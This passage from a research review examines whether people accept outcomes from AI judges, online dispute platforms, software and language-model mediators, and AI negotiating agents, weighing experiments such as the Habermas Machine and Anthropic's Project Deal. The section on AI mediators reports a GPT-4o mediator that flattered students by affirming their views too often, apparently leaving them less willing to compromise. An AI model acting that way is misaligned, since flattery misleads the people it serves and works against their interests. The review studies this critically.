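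Such a thin review may work for at least two reasons. Participants may assume that even a quick look would catch a serious mistake, in which case they overestimate what the reviewer does. Or they may want a person to be answerable for the decision, and whoever signs it is answerable however little time it took. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by telling participants that the judge had approved each of the last thousand recommendations unchanged. This should lower their ratings sharply if they mainly expect the reviewer to catch errors, and much less if they mainly want someone to hold responsible.

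Human review closed the gap between human and robot courts completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. An earlier summary of the first of the two experiments, by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, ACLE (2025), reports that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Both results could be explained by Black participants having less confidence in judges to begin with, so that they lose less when a machine replaces the judge and gain less when a judge reviews the machine. This is only a guess, and findings about groups within a sample are usually less reliable than the overall result. Still, human review may reassure people only if they trust the reviewer.

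A smaller experiment is consistent with the overall result. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 264 people evaluate a legal decision and told them it came from a human, an AI or both together. People rated the AI's decisions significantly lower on procedural fairness and treatment of the parties, and rated the joint decisions much like the human ones. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between joint and human decisions.

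By contrast, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought an algorithmic procedure was, although they thought it fairer if they could contest the decision. Perhaps oversight is too vague to reassure people, whereas a named judge who makes the final decision is easy to picture. The legal setting could also matter. The result is at least a reason not to assume that a human reviewer would close the gap outside the courtroom.

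### Judging a stranger's case

The main weakness of this research is that almost all the participants read about somebody else. They read a page about John Smith, or a letter to a mother they would never meet, and gave a numerical rating. Nobody in these experiments lost a camera refund or spent a night in jail.

Relying on people who only read about a case could make the gap look too small. On the relational account, a person's own standing is what matters, and a stranger reading about the case has no such stake in it. The reader may reasonably conclude that a party had his say because he spoke into a microphone, even though the party might have found it humiliating. Early courtroom experiments suggest that participants and observers often agree, since both preferred the adversary trial, but both groups were watching human beings.

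Other features of the experiments could make the gap look too large. In a short text, the words "an algorithm" draw attention to what the researchers are varying, whereas a real party would also think about the amount, the reasons and the other side's behaviour. In addition, John and the German applicants always lost. Procedure matters most when the outcome is poor, so people who win before an AI judge may care much less about it.

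Rating a decision as fair is also different from accepting it. If the two were related as in the first Swedish experiment, the fairness gap of about 0.1 would lower acceptance by only about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. This estimate is rough because it applies a result about Swedish local policy to American bail hearings. But it suggests that a real gap in survey ratings can change few people's behaviour.

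Experiments with real money avoid part of the problem, because participants judge decisions about themselves. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, the gap was only about a quarter of a point. In another, groups of five played for points worth 3.7 cents each. Four members each received 200 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. Anyone who put in less than 200 had to pay a penalty, and chose whether a computer or the fifth member would set it.

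Those who had held back a lot tended to choose the computer when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. Afterwards, people thought penalties from humans and computers were about equally fair, with one exception. When a human could choose between a mild and a severe penalty and chose the mild one, people thought it fairer than the same mild penalty from the computer, which had picked at random. The difference disappeared when the human had to follow a fixed table. People evidently gave the human credit for choosing to be lenient, which a computer picking at random couldn't do. Unlike this computer, an AI adjudicator could weigh the tenant's circumstances and explain why it was being lenient, and it might then get some of that credit.

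The equal ratings call for some caution because participants rated only the punisher they had chosen, so people who would have hated a computer's penalty could avoid it. The penalties were real, but nobody had a case to argue, so the experiment tests whether people mind a machine deciding about them but not whether they would feel heard by one.

### AI arbitration in use

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator offers no oral hearing, but a human finalises each award. The experiments on human review suggest that parties would consider this process about as fair as a decision by a human arbitrator who read the same documents. They also suggest that the parties' opinion would depend little on how carefully the human checked the award, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of the checking.

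Both sides must agree to use the service, so its lack of awards by March 2026 doesn't show that it is unfair. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. If both parties to a dispute chose it independently at that rate, they would agree to use it in only about 40% of cases. If each had a 30% chance of choosing it, they would agree in 9%. A party who benefits from delay also has a reason to refuse any fast procedure, whether a human or an AI decides.

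The need for consent will also make the evidence harder to interpret once AI arbitrators issue awards. Parties who agree to an AI arbitrator presumably dislike the idea less than those who refuse, so their reactions will probably be more favourable than those of people who had no choice. Construction companies with lawyers may also care less about being heard than a tenant who feels her landlord has called her dirty.

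A deposit scheme would be a better place to test whether people care how long a human spends checking an AI-drafted decision. The scheme could take tenants and landlords who had all agreed to an AI-drafted decision with human review, randomly assign their cases to a five-minute or a one-hour check, and tell both sides which they had received. It could then record who complained and who would use the service again. If people with their own money at stake were as indifferent to the length of the check as the readers of John Smith's case, the worry about human-washing would be much more serious.

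## AI mediation and online dispute resolution

Unlike an adjudicator's ruling, a mediator's proposal takes effect only if both sides agree. If people are less accepting when an AI mediates, more mediations should end without a deal, or people should settle and feel worse about it. The argument's third premise, that handing the task to AI removes or weakens people's participation, again looks doubtful. The tenant can still refuse any figure, and she loses her voice only if the software limits what she can say.

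### From a complaint form to a decision

*Online dispute resolution* (ODR) means settling disputes through an online platform, with or without a human third party. It began in the mid-1990s, when people started buying things from distant strangers and courts were impractical for disputes over small sums. At first, human mediators worked over the internet, as Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh explain in *Digital Justice* (2014).

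The auction site eBay soon moved much of the work to software, in what Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy call the first system of its kind. A buyer picked her complaint from a list, such as an item that never arrived, and said what she wanted. The system sent this to the seller with some standard replies to choose from. If the two couldn't settle, a person could step in to mediate or, in later versions, to decide the dispute.

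Courts and tribunals began to adopt the idea in the 2010s, mostly for small claims, traffic cases and family disputes. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, one of the pioneers, can take a case through five stages:

1. *Diagnosis*: a free online tool asks questions in everyday language and explains the person's rights and options.
2. *Claim and response*: the person files a claim, and the other side has to respond or risk losing by default.
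3. *Negotiation*: the two sides try to settle by themselves.
4. *Facilitation*: a human case manager helps them look for an agreement, much as a mediator would.
5. *Decision*: if they still disagree, a tribunal member decides, usually on written evidence.

Several administrative tribunals in Israel are also moving their cases online, from first filing to settlement or decision, according to the Dispute Resolution Automation Lab's *Online Justice Systems*.

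If a scheme like this handled the tenant's deposit, she would have less freedom at the start than in a conversation. If the form listed "damage" and "cleaning" but had no box for a broken extractor fan, she couldn't make her best point until a human read her evidence. But the same form could remind her to upload the check-in photographs, which she might forget when facing the landlord in person. So software can increase or reduce her process control, depending on which questions the form includes.

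Some platforms also generate offers. *Online courts* (Mentovich and Rabinovich Einy) describes algorithms that suggest wording to the parties, highlight where they agree and disagree, or split the difference between them. In one version of the last method, each side privately enters a limit. If the tenant will take no less than £450 and the landlord will pay no more than £550, the program settles the case at £500. If the tenant's limit is £450 and the landlord's is £430, there is no deal, even though the limits are only £20 apart.

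This method gives the tenant a veto but almost no voice. She never mentions the extractor fan, and the landlord never answers her. The method also rewards exaggeration. If she had entered £530 instead of £450, she would have got £540, but if she had entered more than £550, there would have been no deal. She might be happy with £540 and still feel that nobody had considered whether she deserved it.

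### Who takes part online

Mentovich and Rabinovich Einy found only a few empirical studies of how written online proceedings affect the process and the people in it. The most useful ones concern US traffic cases. The law professor J. J. Prescott set up Matterhorn, an American court platform, partly for people with outstanding warrants, who often stay away from court because they are afraid to appear in person. Drivers with an unjustified ticket may stay away because they can't take time off work.

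Several studies have found that moving traffic cases online made courts more efficient and easier to use. People who would otherwise have paid the fine without arguing participate more when they use a written online process, however impersonal it is.

Written online proceedings may also treat people more equally. *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?* (2020), which evaluated the platform, found that fines and charge reductions differed by drivers' race and age in physical courtrooms, but that these differences disappeared in similar cases handled in writing online. A decision-maker who reads a written explanation has fewer cues to a driver's race or age than one who sees the driver. The article discloses that Prescott co-founded and part-owns the company that makes the platform. Independent replication would therefore be useful, especially since other courts may buy such systems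 because of this evidence.

Equal fines don't show that drivers felt heard. *Legitimacy and online proceedings* warns that written messages lack the body language and tone of voice of a live conversation, so people may feel that the court has treated them less well and think less of it. Mentovich and Rabinovich Einy report that both procedural justice and access to justice matter to the perceived legitimacy of online proceedings. A driver could therefore find the exchange cold and still think well of the court because it let her answer from home at night.

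People seem to dislike the idea of mediating by text. In *Justice via chat?*, Wolfs, Shestowsky and Goldfarb (2024) had participants imagine being a party in two cases and rank three ways of holding the mediation. Participants generally disfavoured text. They tended to follow their hypothetical attorney's recommendation, but less so when the attorney recommended text. Even a trusted adviser may therefore find it hard to persuade people to mediate by chat.

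Real users can be more positive. According to a summary of *Getting Divorced Online* (Gramatikov and Klaming, 2012), Dutch couples who tried an online divorce procedure thought it was fair. But people willing to divorce online are probably on better terms than most divorcing couples, and couples who think a process is fair may still break their agreement.

A platform's figures about its own users need particular care. For example, a platform might receive 1,000 claims, of which 400 end by default because the other side never logs in, 300 settle, and 300 are decided by the tribunal. The platform could truthfully report that half of disputes settled when both sides took part, or that only 30% of all claims did. If one user in five answers a survey and 80% of them are satisfied, the true share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. The people who never logged in are presumably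 the least likely to reply.

A default also counts as "not contesting" the outcome, even if the person didn't understand the notice or never saw it. So a high rate of uncontested results could mean that a platform is fair or that it is confusing.

Even a complete survey would not show how the same people would have felt about a courtroom. To learn that, a court would have to randomly assign cases to the online and ordinary procedures. Many courts adopted ODR without such evidence. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Researchers Can Help Courts Understand Whether Litigants Think the Civil Legal System* (2021) notes that some courts were using it before the pandemic pushed courts online on a large scale, while the evidence about its effects on their core functions was incomplete.

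### More agreements, less credit

Laboratory experiments, which do have control groups, suggest that software can mediate quite well without getting much credit for it. One research group has been testing such a program since 2004. The current version, VienNA, works without a language model. When a negotiation stalls, each negotiator answers the program's questions about the issues and how the talks have gone. The program calculates how flexible they are being and shows them on a grid whether they are heading for a fair agreement, a one-sided one or none. It then gives advice suited to the problem, such as dividing the issues into parts if they are complex.

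In the first three experiments, people played delegates from two fictitious nations with seven issues to settle in a conflict resembling the one before the 2003 Iraq War. In one experiment, negotiators who used the program reached more agreements than those who spent the time reflecting, and they liked the outcome better. But they did not find the program more helpful than the others found reflecting.

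Another of the three experiments compared the program with a human mediator who followed a script. Negotiators who used the program on separate computers reached as many agreements as those with the human mediator, and those who used it sitting together at one computer reached significantly more. But in both arrangements, people rated the human mediator as more helpful than the program.

These results count against the fourth premise if acceptance means agreeing to a deal, since people reached deals at least as often with a software mediator. They partly support the premise if acceptance means thinking well of the process. However, the human mediator had to follow a script that a good mediator would often abandon, and participants were negotiating for a fictional country, which makes concessions easy.

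A later experiment at Aarhus University in Denmark added a robot. The 286 participants represented Sarah and Peter, who were splitting up the technology company they owned. Both wanted the same patent, and each had heard privately from an investor who might buy it, so they could solve the problem by sharing what they knew. They negotiated for 15 minutes, went through mediation separately (the control group took a short break instead), and then negotiated for up to 30 more minutes. The mediator was a person, the VienNA program on a screen, or a Telenoid, a small robot with a minimal human appearance.

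| Mediator | Effect on agreements, compared with no mediator (*r*) | Satisfaction with the result (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.41 | 5.11 |
| Screen | 0.30 | 4.82 |
| Human | 0.17 | 4.55 |
| None | – | 3.92 |

A zero in the middle column would mean no difference from the control group. The robot produced significantly more agreements than the human mediator. The screen and the human did not differ significantly in the number of agreements or in how satisfied people were with them as mediators. All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether the mediator had led to a fair agreement.

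The robot's success is weak evidence about AI, because a human operator in the next room spoke through it. All the mediators used VienNA's questions and advice. The researchers suspect that the robot's novelty made people think more creatively, and its users did invent more unusual deals. If novelty was the cause, the benefit would probably fade once people got used to the robot. The screen gives better evidence of how people react to software, and it did about as well as a person.

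In other respects, people still preferred a mediator with a face and a voice. Those who had the human or the robot were more likely than those who had the on-screen questionnaire to think that the mediator helped them address problems in the negotiation. There was weaker evidence that they also trusted the other party more. The relational account of voice would predict this, since a questionnaire can't convey much regard for the people answering it.

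According to the researchers' analysis, the robot group seems to have been more satisfied with the result than the human and control groups partly because it reached more agreements. But the control group had only a five-minute break, while each mediated participant had a 25-minute session and a similar wait, so some of the apparent benefit of mediation may come from having more time to think.

The human mediators in Aarhus were physically present, so the comparison with the screen can't separate the effect of having a human mediator from the effect of having someone in the room. Sela (2018), in *Can Computers Be Fair?*, compared software with humans in both mediation and arbitration, all online, and measured how disputants experienced procedural justice. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite her work as evidence that attitudes to AI depend partly on who controls the outcome. That would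 make sense, because a tenant who worries that software will misjudge the worktop has much less to fear if the software can only suggest a figure.

### When a provably fair split seems unfair

Some software goes further than splitting the difference and calculates a division that is fair by a mathematical definition. Suppose two flatmates, Anna and Ben, are moving out and have to divide a sofa, a television and a bicycle. Each divides 100 points among the three items according to how much they want each one.

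| | Sofa | Television | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Ben | 35 | 45 | 20 |

The program gives Anna the sofa and Ben the rest. Anna gets 60 of her points and Ben gets 65 of his, so each receives more than half of the total value by their own valuation. The split is also *envy-free*, meaning neither would rather have the other's share, because Anna values Ben's things at 40 and Ben values the sofa at 35.

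In 2017, Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal studied how people react to divisions made by an algorithm. In their first study, about a third of participants thought the algorithm's decisions were less than fair. In their second, participants considered them less fair than decisions reached through group discussion, though this depended on how much influence participants had in the group and how much they knew about programming.

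Participants had sensible reasons to object. The algorithm used one definition of fairness, though people had several, and it did not account for generosity. Ben might gladly give up the television because Anna is about to spend a month at home after an operation, but he can only express that in points by pretending not to want it. People also made mistakes when they turned their preferences into numbers, and if Anna typed 60 without much thought, the proof that her share is fair means little.

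Lee and Baykal's comparison is the clearest case in which an outcome that was good by a formal standard failed to win people over. It supports the second premise, since discussion gives people a chance to explain themselves. But discussion also lets them decide the result, which may be a different split. The comparison therefore can't show whether people valued being heard, valued having control, or simply preferred the other split. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) later examined whether transparency and some control over the outcome would make such algorithms seem fairer.

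### Language models as mediators

Unlike these programs, a language model can read Ben's explanation and respond to it. It is still unclear whether people settle more readily, or feel better about settling, when a model mediates. Most research so far has addressed the easier question of whether models write good messages.

In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), evaluators compared how language models and human annotators would have intervened in the same disputes. They rated the model's choice of intervention as good as the human's or better in 62% of cases, and its message as good or better in 84%. The evaluators were not parties to the disputes, and Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy point out that they were not expert mediators either. A calm, balanced message that impresses an outsider can still infuriate a party who thinks the other side is lying.

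*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses language models to play the disputants as well. At the end, each model receives a prompt to reflect on its "true concerns and interests" and to accept the outcome, reject it or remain undecided. It receives another prompt to report how satisfied it is. This is a cheap way to try out a mediation procedure before using it with people, but it is not evidence about whether people would accept the outcome, because the models have nothing at stake.

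#### Common ground on political questions

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. It works with groups whose members disagree about social or political issues. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second component predicts how much each member would like each draft and uses these predictions to rank the drafts.

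According to Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy's summary of the results, participants consistently preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and fairer. Participants' opinions also moved closer together, and the statements left room for minority views, which sometimes swayed others.

These participants were real people expressing their own opinions, so the experiment is good evidence that a machine can use what people tell it. It also suggests that AI could give people more voice, because a program can take account of every contribution in a large group. But the participants were not in a dispute that they had to settle. A person can endorse a well-written statement about public policy without giving anything up, whereas the landlord who endorses a well-written settlement has to pay 520 pounds.

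#### An argument about a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) used a language model in a live dispute. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play an online seller. In the scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived, and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other.

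They could bargain over the refund, the two reviews and whether anyone apologised. Before starting, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show which mattered most, and could earn up to three dollars extra for a good deal. Some sellers had no mediator, some had another online worker as mediator, and some had a pair of GPT-5 models, one of which decided when to intervene while the other wrote the messages.

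| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58.0% |

The AI had the best record, but the differences were not statistically significant. With groups this small, the true gap between the AI and the human could plausibly be anything from 30 percentage points in the AI's favour to 8 in the human's. The results therefore rule out little more than a very large loss of agreements from using AI, at least compared with amateurs.

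Sellers' messages contained less anger, fear and sadness after the AI intervened, whereas the human mediators had no detectable effect. Hale and Gratch used another language model to measure these emotions, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with those of human readers. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides update their reviews. A typical message from a human mediator only reminded the buyer and seller that they would have to compromise.

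When the two sides cared about different things, and so had more to gain from trading, sellers scored more points with the AI than with a human mediator. The two sides' combined points were also higher with the AI, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI probably did better because it made better proposals, although the experiment can't confirm this. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had allocated its points, which mediators in real disputes have to find out by asking.

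The main limitation for the four-premise argument is that sellers apparently learned only afterwards who had been an AI. The experiment therefore measures how well the model mediates, but hardly measures how people react to knowing that the mediator is a machine. Hale and Gratch also report no ratings of fairness or satisfaction. In terms of the earlier worked example, the study gives evidence about how far AI might raise *O*, the quality of the outcome, but almost none about *P*, how fair the process seems. The buyer was also always a language model, so each dispute had only one human party.

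In one dispute mediated by a human, both sides said they would exchange the jersey for a full refund, which settled the question of money. But the seller wanted an apology, and the buyer refused to give one unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller then said that he or she didn't negotiate with customers like this, and the talks collapsed. If people care that much about who was in the wrong, better financial terms will not be enough, whether a human or an AI mediates.

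#### The same advice from a person

*AI vs. Human Mediation in Negotiations* (Li, 2025) reports a small undergraduate thesis experiment that varied little besides who delivered suggestions to the proposer. One participant proposed how to divide 40 units, worth two dollars, and another accepted or refused, for up to three rounds. After a refusal, some proposers received a suggestion from an AI. Others had a human mediator, who could pass on an AI-written suggestion or stay silent.

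All the groups without a mediator eventually agreed, as did 98% of those with the AI and 95% of those with the human. Average satisfaction was 5.98 out of 7 without a mediator, 5.6 with the AI and 6.49 with the human. Most groups settled in the first round, before any mediator had given advice, so these averages mostly reflect something other than the advice. They don't show that people like a machine's advice better when a person delivers it. Among the few groups that did receive advice, the estimated benefits of the AI and the human were too uncertain to tell apart.

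Without a mediator, proposers' opening offers averaged 23.8 units, more than half. When proposers knew that a mediator might step in later, they offered 17.0 (AI) or 18.6 (human), and the other players refused more often. Li interprets the change as greater fairness, because offers were on average closer to an equal split, but the people receiving them were offered less. Alternatively, proposers may have taken more risks because they expected help if the first offer failed. If parties to real disputes did the same, offering a mediator of either kind could make early agreement less likely.

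#### Talking to each side beforehand

Human mediators often speak to each party privately before bringing them together, but they also often skip this step. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% did no substantive preparation of this kind in civil cases and 61% did none in family cases. An AI that prepares people for mediation would therefore often give them an extra opportunity to explain themselves, without replacing a human who would have done this work.

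Bergen and Kraus tested an AI mediator on 38 students preparing for a role-played conflict with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked for 8 to 10 minutes with either a professional mediator or a system built on GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, average trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. Students in both groups also became more confident of an outcome that would suit everyone. The AI estimated what students wanted more accurately than the professionals did, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

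So a short conversation with an AI can build about as much trust as one with a professional, at least among students with no real roommate to face. But the AI was too agreeable. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages, and some students complained that it was too positive. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a professional rated them less important (by 0.36). Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that the AI made people more entrenched and the professionals made them more flexible.

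The students never negotiated, so nobody knows whether the difference would have kept them from reaching an agreement. But the difference suggests a problem that the four premises overlook. An AI mediator could give the tenant every opportunity to talk about her extractor fan and agree with her so warmly that she becomes less willing to settle. This may be fairly easy to correct. In a second study, Bergen and Kraus instructed the model to challenge vague answers and ask how the roommates might see things, and the share of affirming messages fell to about 17%.

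## Deals made by one's own AI agent

A tenant who uses an AI representative is no longer part of the conversation, as she would be with an AI mediator. She explains her case to the agent, which later reports that the landlord will return 520 pounds. The argument's third premise, that handing the task to AI removes or weakens participation, is most plausible here. If the argument holds in any situation, it should hold in this one, and people should be less willing to accept deals their own agents made.

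### What people want besides good terms

In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) called the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation *subjective value*. They asked 103 students, Boston residents, and union and management negotiators to recall one business negotiation and one personal one, and to list everything that had mattered to them. Half listed nothing about the terms of the deal. The rest rated the terms no more important than the other things they listed.

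These results probably understate how much people care about money in a dispute like the tenant's, because the researchers defined negotiation as any situation in which people must communicate with someone else to accomplish a goal. That definition would include persuading a friend to see a different film.

Fifteen negotiation experts then sorted 40 cards, each with an example of something people had valued, into groups of their own choosing. Their sorting revealed four parts of subjective value, which Curhan and colleagues turned into a questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory. The middle column of the table draws on a description by Elfenbein and the wording of the questions in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025). The last column is an inference from those questions, not a research finding.

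| Feelings about... | What the person judges | What changes if an AI bargains |
|---|---|---|
| The terms | Whether the deal benefits them, is balanced and fits standards such as precedent | Nothing directly, though the terms may improve |
| Oneself | Whether they lost face, felt competent and kept to their principles | They have no performance of their own to judge |
| The process | Whether the other side listened to them and the process was fair | The other side hears only what the agent passes on |
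| The relationship | Whether they trust the other side and could deal with them again | They may never speak to the other side |

Delegation therefore directly affects three of the four parts, while the argument is mainly about the process. The effect on people's feelings about themselves could be good or bad. A tenant who dreads haggling avoids the risk of losing face, but she also can't take pride in the negotiation. She may also feel less responsible for how the agent behaves. According to Young (2020), Jonathan Mell and colleagues found that less experienced negotiators were more willing to be deceitful when an AI agent negotiated for them. People might therefore be content with deals they would have been ashamed to make in person.

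Damage to the relationship might not show until later. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better after the first round got better results in the second, even after the researchers adjusted for their financial results in the first. Their feelings, but not their financial results, also predicted whether they wanted to negotiate with the same person again. This could matter a lot to a tenant who wants her boiler fixed next winter, though it matters little to one who is moving out.

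Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who focused on ambitious targets got better deals but were less happy with them. An agent that begins by asking the tenant for her ideal figure might have both effects. She would then be less satisfied with her 520 pounds for a reason unrelated to her absence from the bargaining.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal comes closest to a direct test, because people judged deals that AI agents had made for them over their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each spent less than 10 minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled in the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal. One employee collected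 his purchases and found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over 4,000 dollars. Participants were broadly satisfied, most said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings were close to the balanced midpoint of 4.

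This is some evidence against the argument, because the employees had very little part in the process after a short interview and were still happy with the results. But unlike many users of AI agents, they had the chance to watch. Anthropic let them see two of its four parallel markets, including the real one, though it didn't say which was real. The litigants in Shestowsky's survey similarly preferred to let a lawyer speak for them but still wanted to be present.

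#### Stronger and weaker agents

The parallel markets were part of a second experiment, which Anthropic kept secret from the participants. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants saw and rated their results from all four markets before they learned which market was real and how the markets differed.

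| Measure | Result with the stronger model | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | 0.22 higher | No |
| Fairness rating of a deal (1–7) | 4.05, against 4.06 with the weaker model | No |
| Ranking by the 28 people who had each model once | 17 ranked its market higher, 11 ranked it lower | No |

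Sellers with the stronger model got higher prices, by roughly 13% of the average price of about 20 dollars. In one case, the stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for 65 dollars, and the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for 38. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents got worse deals without noticing.

That may well be true, but the survey data are too limited to establish it. With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the stronger model's results could plausibly be from about 42% to 76%. The stronger model's deals could also have been up to 0.7 points more satisfying. People also ranked everything their agent had bought and sold, so those who preferred the weaker model's market might have noticed the worse prices but liked what their agent bought.

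The nearly identical fairness ratings are also hard to interpret. If one end of the scale meant "unfair to the seller" and the other "unfair to the buyer", a weak agent's ratings could still average 4, because selling for too little and paying too much would be rated toward opposite ends. If the ends meant "unfair to me" and "unfair to the other person", both kinds of bad deal would be rated toward the same end and would not cancel out.

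The disadvantage of having a weaker agent varies in size between studies. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid only around 2% more than when both agents were equally capable.

#### How far the results apply

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the model, so they were presumably much more comfortable with it than most people. The stakes were low, with a median price of 12 dollars. They were dealing with colleagues, who are unlikely to cheat each other, and nobody had accused anyone of wrongdoing. They handed over the goods, but they had agreed in advance to do so, and refusing would have let down a colleague.

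No employees bargained for themselves, so the ratings show that people can be satisfied with deals in which they had little part, but not whether they would have been more satisfied with deals they had made themselves. All the agents in the real market used the stronger model, so nobody lost money because of a weaker one, and the comparison between the models relies on people's opinions of deals, most of which never took place.

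### Advisers, coaches and delegates

AI can also help people bargain without taking over. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help from the same language model. The *adviser* recommended a move, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The *coach* commented on a move after the person had drafted it. The *delegate* made the move itself and explained why, and the person could not stop it.

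The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had private values for the chips, so two players could both gain when each gave up chips the other valued more. On each turn, one player made an offer, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, one with each kind of help, and could choose on every turn whether to use it.

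The researchers measured success as a group's gains divided by the most it could have gained. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of that maximum.

| Kind of help | Would choose it next time | Used it to make offers | Used it to answer offers | Change in group gains (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | 29% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | 27% | +2.6 |
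| Delegate | 19% | 49% | 26% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. Participants preferred the adviser by a wide margin, although the groups with access to the delegate earned the most. One participant who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

The delegate's advantage is uncertain, however. It was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033) but not after the researchers corrected for testing all three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). The evidence for an increase in individual earnings was also suggestive at best. Because the groups without AI came from an earlier study, some of the difference could be due to differences between the two studies' participants.

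Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a *human filter*. When people could change the AI's suggestions, they often made them more cautious or ignored them. They altered 29% of the offers they asked the adviser to suggest. About 49% of these changes made the trade smaller, and 37% made it larger. After hearing from the coach, they changed only 31% of their draft offers and kept their original decision to accept or decline an offer 96% of the time.

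This explanation is plausible for the coach but less convincing for the adviser. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help created almost as much value for the two traders as the delegate's did (3.20 compared with 3.29). Most of the difference between the two kinds of game came from offers people made without AI, which created 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The researchers suggest that the delegate's good offers improved everyone's trading, but they acknowledge that skilled players may have preferred to make their own offers when the only alternative was the delegate.

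The preference for the adviser supports the fourth premise less than it seems to, because participants didn't know they were giving up money for control. The researchers deliberately didn't tell them that the AI bargained better than most people, and participants earned only about 60 cents more per game with the delegate than with the adviser. Their choices therefore don't show how much money they would knowingly give up to keep control. Measuring that would require telling participants what each kind of help usually earns before they choose.

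People also made these choices before or between deals, and earlier evidence suggests that the procedure people choose may not be the one whose results they accept most readily. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, most people chose the algorithm but liked its decisions slightly less. Conversely, a tenant who would prefer an adviser might still be content with the 520 pounds if a delegate negotiated it.

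The results suggest that people can delegate part of a negotiation and still take part in it. People used the AI for offers on roughly half of their turns but mostly answered offers themselves. In the tenant's case, that would mean letting the agent write to the landlord while she decides what to do about his replies. She would keep decision control and give up only part of the arguing. She could also participate less, by only approving the final deal, but it is unclear whether people would study what they sign.

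### How much the instructions matter

Under the instrumental account of voice, instructing an agent counts as having a say only if the instructions change the result. Two experiments seem to have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000, and the seller could trade the car in for $18,000, so any price in between left both better off. Each person wrote one "strategic playbook" for the buyer and one for the seller, could test them in as many simulated negotiations as they liked, and earned a bonus based on how well their agents did. Other participants haggled over the same car in person.

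Although the agents were built on the same model, their results varied, if anything, more than those of people who negotiated for themselves. Imas and colleagues converted the wording of the agents' instructions into numbers and found that it accounted for 63% of the variation in results. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, even though the agents had no information about these characteristics. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent effectively *machine fluency*.

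In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what buyers paid, or what sellers received once Anthropic adjusted for their asking prices. But people who wanted an aggressive agent also set asking prices about 26 dollars higher on average, and their items sold for roughly 6 dollars more. The employees could apparently influence their deals through the asking price, which is also an instruction to the agent, but not by requesting an aggressive style.

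The experiments also differed in how much work people put into their instructions. Imas's participants wrote and tested a strategy, whereas Anthropic's staff answered questions for a few minutes. The tenant would probably influence her result more by setting a minimum of 450 pounds and telling the agent when to mention the extractor fan than by asking it to be tough.

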